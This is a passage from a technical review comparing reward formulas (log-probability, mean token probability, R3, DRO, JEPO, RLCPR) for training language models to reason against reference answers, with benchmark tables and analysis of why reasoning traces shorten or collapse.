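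For ParaRev, a language model judge (OpenAI's o4-mini) compares the trained and untrained models' revisions of a paragraph with an expert's revision and picks the one that better reflects the expert's changes. The score is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins. RaR-Medicine also uses a win rate, but the judge follows a list of criteria written for each medical question. The judge compares each pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first or second position.

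In ContractNLI, a model must decide whether a contract entails, contradicts or does not mention each of 17 statements. The metric is macro-F1, which is the average of the three labels' F1 scores, each combining precision and recall. The metric for FinQA is the share of numerical answers that are correct.

| | ParaRev | RaR-Medicine | ContractNLI | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reference length (tokens) | 258 | 116 | 1,204 | 6 |
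| Metric (%) | Win rate | Win rate | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
| No training | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| Mean log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| Mean token probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| R3 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| Full DRO | 63.7 | 57.6 | 84.5 | 68.4 |

The R3 reward gives extra weight to reference tokens whose probability varies between traces. Full DRO also filters out uninformative prompts and, except on FinQA, checks the answers.

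Xu and colleagues label the mean log-probability row "VeriFree" and describe VeriFree as averaging log-probabilities. VeriFree actually rewards the sequence probability, so this row is not evidence about VeriFree. The summed log-probability should have scored the same as the mean, apart from chance, because the two are equivalent under group standardisation when the reward has no answer term. The row is therefore evidence about the sum as well.

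The log-probability reward improved results on contracts and financial questions (FinQA), but not on the two open-ended tasks. The mean token probability beat it by 4.8, 4.3 and 4.6 points on the three tasks with long references, but by only 0.4 on FinQA. The small gap on FinQA is consistent with the results for short mathematical answers, where greedy accuracy hardly depended on which reward was used. The different model may also have contributed.

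R3's lead over the mean token probability does not grow steadily with reference length. It was 2.4 points on ContractNLI, which has by far the longest references, and 3.5 points on ParaRev, though the two metrics are not directly comparable. This suggests that the number of filler tokens is not all that matters. Xu and colleagues point out that the contract answers follow a fixed format, in which most tokens have a high and stable probability. A thousand such tokens may dilute the signal less than 250 tokens whose probabilities fluctuate.

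The ParaRev test set contains about 2,400 paragraphs, so the sampling error of a win rate is about one point. Mean token probability leads by much more than that, while a 49.5% win rate is indistinguishable from no change. But the paper reports no repeated training runs, so the differences could partly reflect chance variation in training. The researchers also kept the checkpoint with the best validation reward. If that was the reward each model was trained on, a reward that tracks quality badly would also have selected a worse checkpoint.

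R3 also learned faster than the mean token probability reward. It reached that reward's best score in 96 steps instead of 288 on ParaRev, 128 instead of 256 on medical questions, and 208 instead of 320 on contracts. The difference was small on FinQA, at 320 steps instead of 384.

Other choices mattered as much as the formula. Adding the answer checks to R3 raised the ParaRev win rate by 3.8 points, more than R3 alone had gained over the mean token probability. Reference quality mattered even more. When Xu and colleagues replaced the human references with the best of four Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers, full DRO fell from 63.7% to 57.4% on ParaRev and from 57.6% to 55.1% on medical questions.

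### Benchmark scores after training on 416-token references

Wang and colleagues compared more formulas than either of the other studies. They trained three base models on the same 200,000 instruction examples, whose references average 416 tokens, and tested them on nine benchmarks covering reasoning, question answering, mathematics, code and instruction following. Every reward used the same group standardisation, subtraction of the empty trace's score and small format loss, along with the answer term that follows from its own formula. This makes the results a fairly clean comparison of formulas, but the rewards do not faithfully reproduce earlier methods. RLPR, for example, has no answer term.

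The table shows the plain average of the nine scores. The paper's averages are about two points higher for the Llama models, but the ranking is the same. In the weighted sums, b is a token's probability after an empty trace.

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.5 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| Summed log-probability | 32.0 | 37.6 | 46.5 |
| Sequence probability | 33.2 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
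| Mean token probability | 33.6 | 43.7 | 48.8 |
| n-th root of the sequence probability | 35.4 | 47.0 | 53.0 |
| Weighted sum, 1/b | 36.3 | 46.7 | 51.3 |
| Weighted sum, −log b | 38.2 | 46.3 | 54.5 |

Training on the summed log-probability gives lower scores than training on the mean token probability on all three models, and lower scores than fine-tuning on two. Nearly all of the gap between the two rewards comes from the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Mistral solves 8.3% of the GSM8K problems when trained on the sum and 65.3% when trained on the mean. Averaged over the other seven benchmarks, the two rewards are within 1.2 points of each other on every model, and the sum is slightly ahead on Mistral.

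The n-th root of the sequence probability scores 3.5 to 9.5 points higher than the summed log-probability. This is surprising at first because the two formulas rank traces identically, and for long references standardisation gives them nearly the same advantages, so their trace terms should be almost equal.

In the answer term, the sum gives each reference token a weight of 1, while the root gives each token a weight equal to the root's value divided by the number of tokens. For a 416-token reference with a root of 0.4, that weight is about 0.001. The most likely explanation is therefore that the sum's answer term, about a thousand times stronger, outweighed the training of the traces and made the method close to ordinary fine-tuning. Weak mathematics scores fit this, since written reasoning usually helps most in mathematics.

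By contrast, Tang and colleagues recommend an answer-term weight of around 1 for long references. But they measure their results on proofs by likelihood, and training directly on reference tokens is an efficient way to raise likelihood.

The root also beats the mean token probability, by 1.9, 3.3 and 4.2 points. This conflicts with what Xu and colleagues found. Their log-probability reward ranks traces exactly as the root does, but it did worse than the mean. Most of the root's lead on Mistral comes from one reading-comprehension benchmark, DROP, but its lead on the 8-billion-parameter Llama also includes large gains in general reasoning.

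One possible cause is the answer term. The root weights all tokens of a reference equally, while the mean favours tokens that the model already predicts well. Another possible cause is the kind of reference. A revised paragraph can contain many arbitrary word choices that distort a log-probability, while worked mathematics and code, which make up a large part of the training data used by Wang and colleagues, may contain fewer. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

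The sequence probability did not stall here as it did on the proofs, and on Mistral it beat the mean token probability. The training data includes many tasks with short answers, on which the sequence probability can work normally, and standardisation enlarges small rewards as long as they don't round to zero. But the paper gives no scores for the models before training, so it is unclear how much they learned from this reward.

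### Why the rankings differ

The best-supported explanation for the disagreement between Kwiatkowski and colleagues and Xu and colleagues is that they used different metrics. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured the likelihood of references and treated fine-tuning as the standard to match. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the references, but the fine-tuned model won only 43.1% of comparisons with the untrained model on ParaRev and 49.7% on medical questions. A reward can therefore match fine-tuning on likelihood without improving the answers.

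A reward for word overlap gave a similar result. Training on it raised the overlap between the model's paragraphs and the experts' revisions from 56.4% to 77.2%, but lowered the win rate to 40.8%.

Training can raise a reference's likelihood without improving the quality of the model's answers, for example by making an improbable style token less improbable. Raising one such token's log-probability from −25 to −4, the range that Xu and colleagues observed, would raise the mean log-probability of a 258-token reference by 0.08. That is six times the largest gap between fine-tuning and any of the four successful rewards in the likelihood study. A judge would probably not notice the change, because the model would still seldom write the token.

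Neither study measured both the likelihood and the judged quality for each reward. No grader scored the proofs, so their likelihoods do not show whether any reward made the models better at proving theorems.

There is also good evidence that the answer term explains the likelihood results. When the term had a meaningful weight, training converged on fine-tuning as the traces disappeared, but when it vanished along with the sequence probability, the models learned little from the proofs. The models in the judged study could improve only by changing what they wrote, and they kept reasoning. Their average ParaRev response grew from 900 to about 1,700 tokens after training on the mean token probability. The likelihood study therefore mostly compared ways of weighting reference tokens, while the judged study compared ways of selecting traces.

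It is less certain that adding an answer term to DRO's experiments would remove the mean token probability's lead over the log-probability. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, every reward had an answer term, and the mean still beat the sum on benchmark scores. The n-th root result suggests that the answer term's strength matters more than its presence.

The role of standardisation is conjecture. In two studies, the mean token probability beat the summed or mean log-probability on long references. Both studies used standardisation, but both also measured the quality of the model's own answers. Nobody has repeated the comparison on long references while changing only the normalisation.

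Model size is no better established as an explanation. Mean token probability beat summed log-probability even on Wang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter Llama, though by only 1.6 points, so the sum is not always better for small models. Prior training in reasoning may matter more than size. Qwen3-14B had already learned to reason at length before DRO training began, and when reasoning traces help from the start, the reward has more useful traces to select from.

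Xu and colleagues used prompt filtering and answer checks only for the full method. They trained with the mean log-probability, the mean token probability and R3 without either, so filtering can't explain the order of these first three rewards in DRO's table.

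## Why do some of these rewards shorten the reasoning?

A reward shortens the reasoning if shorter traces for the same prompt tend to make the reference answer more probable. This is often true at the start of training, because a model may predict a long reference better directly after the question than after its own trace. It is less clear why the traces grow back on short-answer mathematics but stay short on tasks with long references.

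### Where the traces shrink

The table gives the average trace length in tokens that Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured after training. Formatting alone takes up 5 tokens. The MATH figures come from groups of 32 traces, except JEPO's, which come from groups of four.

| Reward | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 327 | 222 | 474 | 226 | 134 | 84 |
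| Sequence probability | 314 | 429 | 470 | 225 | 59 | 17 |
| Mean token probability | 320 | 420 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| Summed log-probability | 299 | 381 | 9 | 5 | 14 | 17 |
| Mean log-probability | 303 | 372 | 9 | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| JEPO | 326 | 363 | 34 | 14 | 15 | 17 |

On MATH, the log-probability rewards shorten the traces early in training, but the traces later grow back. On DeepScaleR, the traces end up longer than before. With the summed log-probability, Llama's traces grow from 355 to 437 tokens and Qwen's from 218 to 533, more than with any other reward.

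On the long references, the reasoning traces collapse and never recover. Mean token probability removes the reasoning as thoroughly as log-probability rewards do, although Kwiatkowski and colleagues treat the collapse mainly as a property of log-probability rewards. Sequence probability preserves the reasoning on the proofs only because the reward there is practically zero, so the model hardly changes. On Alpaca, where sequence probability does change the models, Llama's traces lose more than half their length and Qwen's lose four fifths.

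Unlike the long-reference runs, the short-answer runs also used larger groups and a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Group size does not explain the recovery, since the summed log-probability produced reasoning traces of 284 and 327 tokens on MATH even with groups of four. The penalty may have helped.

### Correlation within each prompt

To find out what starts the decline, Kwiatkowski and colleagues took 100 random problems from a dataset, sampled 1,000 traces for each from the untrained model, and measured how trace length correlates with the log-probability of the reference. They calculated the correlation over all traces pooled, then within each prompt and averaged across prompts. On the proofs, the pooled correlation is slightly positive, while the average within prompts is clearly negative.

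The correlation between trace length and log-probability within each prompt matters more than the pooled correlation, because the trainer compares each trace only with others for the same prompt. Suppose traces of 100, 200 and 300 tokens give one proof log-probabilities of −60, −62 and −64, and traces of 400, 500 and 600 tokens give an easier proof log-probabilities of −40, −42 and −44. The pooled correlation is +0.79 because the easier proof happens to get longer traces, but the correlation within each prompt is −1. The leave-one-out advantages are +3, 0 and −3 for both proofs, so the trainer makes the shortest trace for each proof more likely.

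All the traces for a prompt share one reference, so the summed and mean log-probabilities start with the same tendency to favour short traces.

On MATH, reasoning length within a prompt correlates negatively with the log-probability but slightly positively with the probability. A rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds 2.3 nats to the log-probability but only 0.0009 to the probability. The long traces that the log-probability discourages are therefore probably ones after which the model had little chance of answering correctly.

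These correlations explain why the traces start to shrink under log-probability rewards. They were measured on the untrained model, so they cannot explain why the traces fail to recover. They also do not cover the mean token probability.

### Attempts to keep the traces long

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. They also tried deducting reward for every token by which a trace fell short of a minimum length l₀, which they set to 100, 150, 300 or 500:

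$$R_{\text{length}}(z)=r\cdot\min(|z|-l_0,\,0)$$

They set the penalty rate r by dividing the rise in reward over the first 40 steps of an ordinary run by the fall in trace length over the same steps. If the reward rose by 20 nats while the traces lost 400 tokens, r would be 0.05 nats per token, and a 100-token trace, 200 tokens short of a 300-token minimum, would lose 10 nats. They calculated r separately for each reward, which keeps the penalty's relative weight similar under the sum and the mean. But under the sum, a single rate for the whole dataset is probably too weak for the longest references and too strong for the shortest.

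Both penalties kept the traces longer, but they also made the reference answers less probable. The drop in probability grew as the researchers strengthened the penalty or raised the minimum length.

The warm start, in which the model was first trained to give the reference answer after sampled traces, kept the traces at 100 to 200 tokens. The collapse therefore seems to happen partly because the model has had too little training in answering after a trace. The warm start required an extra round of training and did not improve likelihood over fine-tuning.

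### Competing explanations

Long traces may take longer to improve. The trainer gives each trace one reward, and it is harder to work out which tokens led to it when there are hundreds of them. Short traces would then do better until the long ones caught up. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that this could explain the dip and recovery in mathematics, but not why the sequence probability shows no dip. If this were the cause, they would also have expected a length penalty to help by protecting long traces until they improved.

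They also suggest that the model needs the trace less when the reference is long. The model may carry out hidden reasoning in its internal layers while it processes the reference, and an answer such as "7" leaves almost no room for this. They propose testing the idea on datasets with references of intermediate length. A simpler possibility is that the opening lines of a proof reveal its plan, and the model sees those lines when it predicts the rest.

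The answer term could also outweigh the trace term. If the model learns to predict the reference after any trace, good and bad traces earn similar rewards, and length can account for most of the remaining difference. As traces shorten, the model also gets more practice answering after short ones, which puts long traces at a further disadvantage. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, responses grew longer when the reward was the mean token probability and there was no answer term. This fits the account, but their model had already learned to reason at length.

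A log-probability reward does not need an answer term. *RLP* (2025), a pretraining method, has the model write a short thought before predicting the next token of ordinary text. The reward is how much the thought raises that token's log-probability compared with a prediction made without a thought, and the trainer updates the model only through the thought's tokens.

Wang and colleagues attribute the shortening to the reward formula instead. When they trained two Llama models on long instruction answers, rewarding the mean token probability soon produced short, repetitive traces that an AI judge rated as poor. With the geometric mean and both difficulty-weighted sums, the traces stayed long and varied. This fits their argument that easy tokens dominate the mean token probability.

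A numerical example shows how this could happen. Suppose a reasoning trace raises the probability of one decisive token from 0.1 to 0.9 but, because it sits between the question and the reference, lowers the probability of each of 400 filler tokens from 0.99 to 0.985. The token probabilities gain 0.8 and lose 2.0 in total, so their mean is higher with an empty trace. The summed log-probability gains 2.20 nats and loses 2.03, so it is slightly higher with the reasoning.

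The formula cannot be the whole explanation, because the geometric mean ranks traces in the same order as the mean log-probability, which led to collapse in the experiments of Kwiatkowski and colleagues. Clipping may explain some of the difference. Wang and colleagues set the reward to zero for any trace that does worse than an empty one. Suppose three traces, from longest to shortest, lower the reference answer's log-probability by 6, 4 and 1 nats compared with no trace. Without clipping, a leave-one-out baseline gives the shortest trace an advantage of +4. Clipping would give all three a reward of zero, so training would not favor the shortest.

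Clipping alone does not prevent collapse, since Wang and colleagues also clipped the mean token probability and still saw a collapse. The answer term probably did not cause that collapse, because its weight on each reference token is at most 1/n. For a 416-token reference, this is tiny compared with standardised advantages of around 1. The two studies may therefore have found similar collapses with different causes.

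### Longer training with JEPO

Tang and colleagues found that reasoning can help on proofs. They extracted 58,088 proofs from the same mathematics collection, held out a tenth for testing, and trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their learning curves show that JEPO gave the held-out proofs a higher likelihood than supervised fine-tuning did after the same number of passes over the data, and that it levelled off at a higher likelihood at both model sizes.

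JEPO uses more compute than fine-tuning for the same number of passes, because it generates four traces for every proof. Still, JEPO's higher final level suggests that more fine-tuning would not have closed the gap.

Tang and colleagues trained about ten times as long as Kwiatkowski and colleagues, with a learning rate 25 times lower and more prompts per step (128 for the smaller model and 64 for the larger one, compared with 8). Smaller and less noisy steps may give a model time to learn to use its traces before training removes them. They also penalised badly formatted responses and kept a small penalty for moving away from the original model, which they found helped prevent formatting collapse.

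They describe the traces for long answers as high-level outlines, so a strong answer term does not necessarily eliminate the reasoning. Likelihood improved much more slowly when they cut the weight of the answer term to 0.01 on the 70-billion-parameter model, and it levelled off at a worse value when they removed the term. Their explanation is that the model must still write out the proof after outlining it.

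### Rewards after long traces

Long traces can cause the opposite problem, because the rewards after correct and incorrect traces move closer together as traces get longer. Kao and colleagues reported this in October 2026, using 128 questions from each of their two multiple-choice benchmarks. An untrained Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote eight responses to each question, each up to 1,536 tokens long. The researchers fitted separate curves of reward against length for the correct and incorrect responses.

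These measurements compare different questions, so they have the same weakness as the pooled correlation on the proofs. Hard questions tend to get longer traces, and their difficulty may also be why the rewards are close together. Comparing short and long traces for the same question would separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

The theory behind the finding expresses the log-probability of the reference given the trace as the log-probability of the trace and reference together, minus that of the trace alone. The log-probability of a long model-generated text tends to be close to the negative of the total entropy the model expects over that many tokens, which depends only on the text's length. If both log-probabilities took exactly their expected values, the reward would depend only on the length of the trace. Any other difference in reward between two traces comes from how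 far their log-probabilities deviate from those values.

Kao and colleagues prove that a small difference in length has a negligible effect at nearly all lengths if the average entropy per token eventually stops rising. They also assume that the departures of two long traces become nearly equal, although good and bad reasoning would differ in those departures.

Kao and colleagues cite earlier studies in support, which show that the departures become small per token. But a departure of 0.01 nats per token still adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Those studies also concern text that a model generated itself, whereas after a wrong trace the model would seldom generate the reference. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that when the assumption holds is an open question.

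### Fewer uncertain questions and shorter traces

Kao and colleagues built a training method, RLCPR, on RLPR. Before generating any traces, the trainer appends "In short, the answer is" to each question and measures the entropy of the next three tokens. High-entropy questions more often lead to groups with nearly equal rewards, so the trainer drops 70% of the most uncertain questions but only 20% of the least uncertain, and keeps about 55% overall.

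RLCPR also penalises length in groups where all the traces are long and the rewards are nearly equal. The penalty rises from 0 for the shortest trace to 0.5 for the longest, so it determines most of the advantage in these groups.

With the same 4-billion-parameter model, RLCPR averaged 58.0% accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 56.2% for RLPR. By step 320, RLCPR had generated 0.75 billion tokens and RLPR had generated 1.99 billion. RLCPR scored higher on six benchmarks, with the largest gain on TheoremQA, from 57.1% to 61.1%. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell from 43.4% to 40.7%. That benchmark has only 198 questions, so the difference is about five questions, but Kao and colleagues suggest that the drop may be a real effect of training on easier questions and shorter traces.

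Accuracy on TheoremQA fell from 61.1% to 57.6% when the length penalty applied to every group, and to 52.5% when it began at the first step instead of after 160 steps.

None of this shows which formula is best. RLCPR and RLPR both use the mean token probability, so comparing them tests the sampling and the penalty rather than the formula. The measurements on multiple-choice questions can't distinguish the formulas either, because the mean token probability and sequence probability of a one-letter answer are nearly the same.

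The theory concerns the sequence probability. If that lost its signal, the log-probabilities and the n-th root would too, but the mean token probability could still differ. For example, token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 have about the same product as three probabilities of 0.185, but the means are 0.54 and 0.185. The proof therefore does not strictly cover the reward that RLCPR uses, and it leaves open whether any remaining difference in the mean reflects better reasoning.
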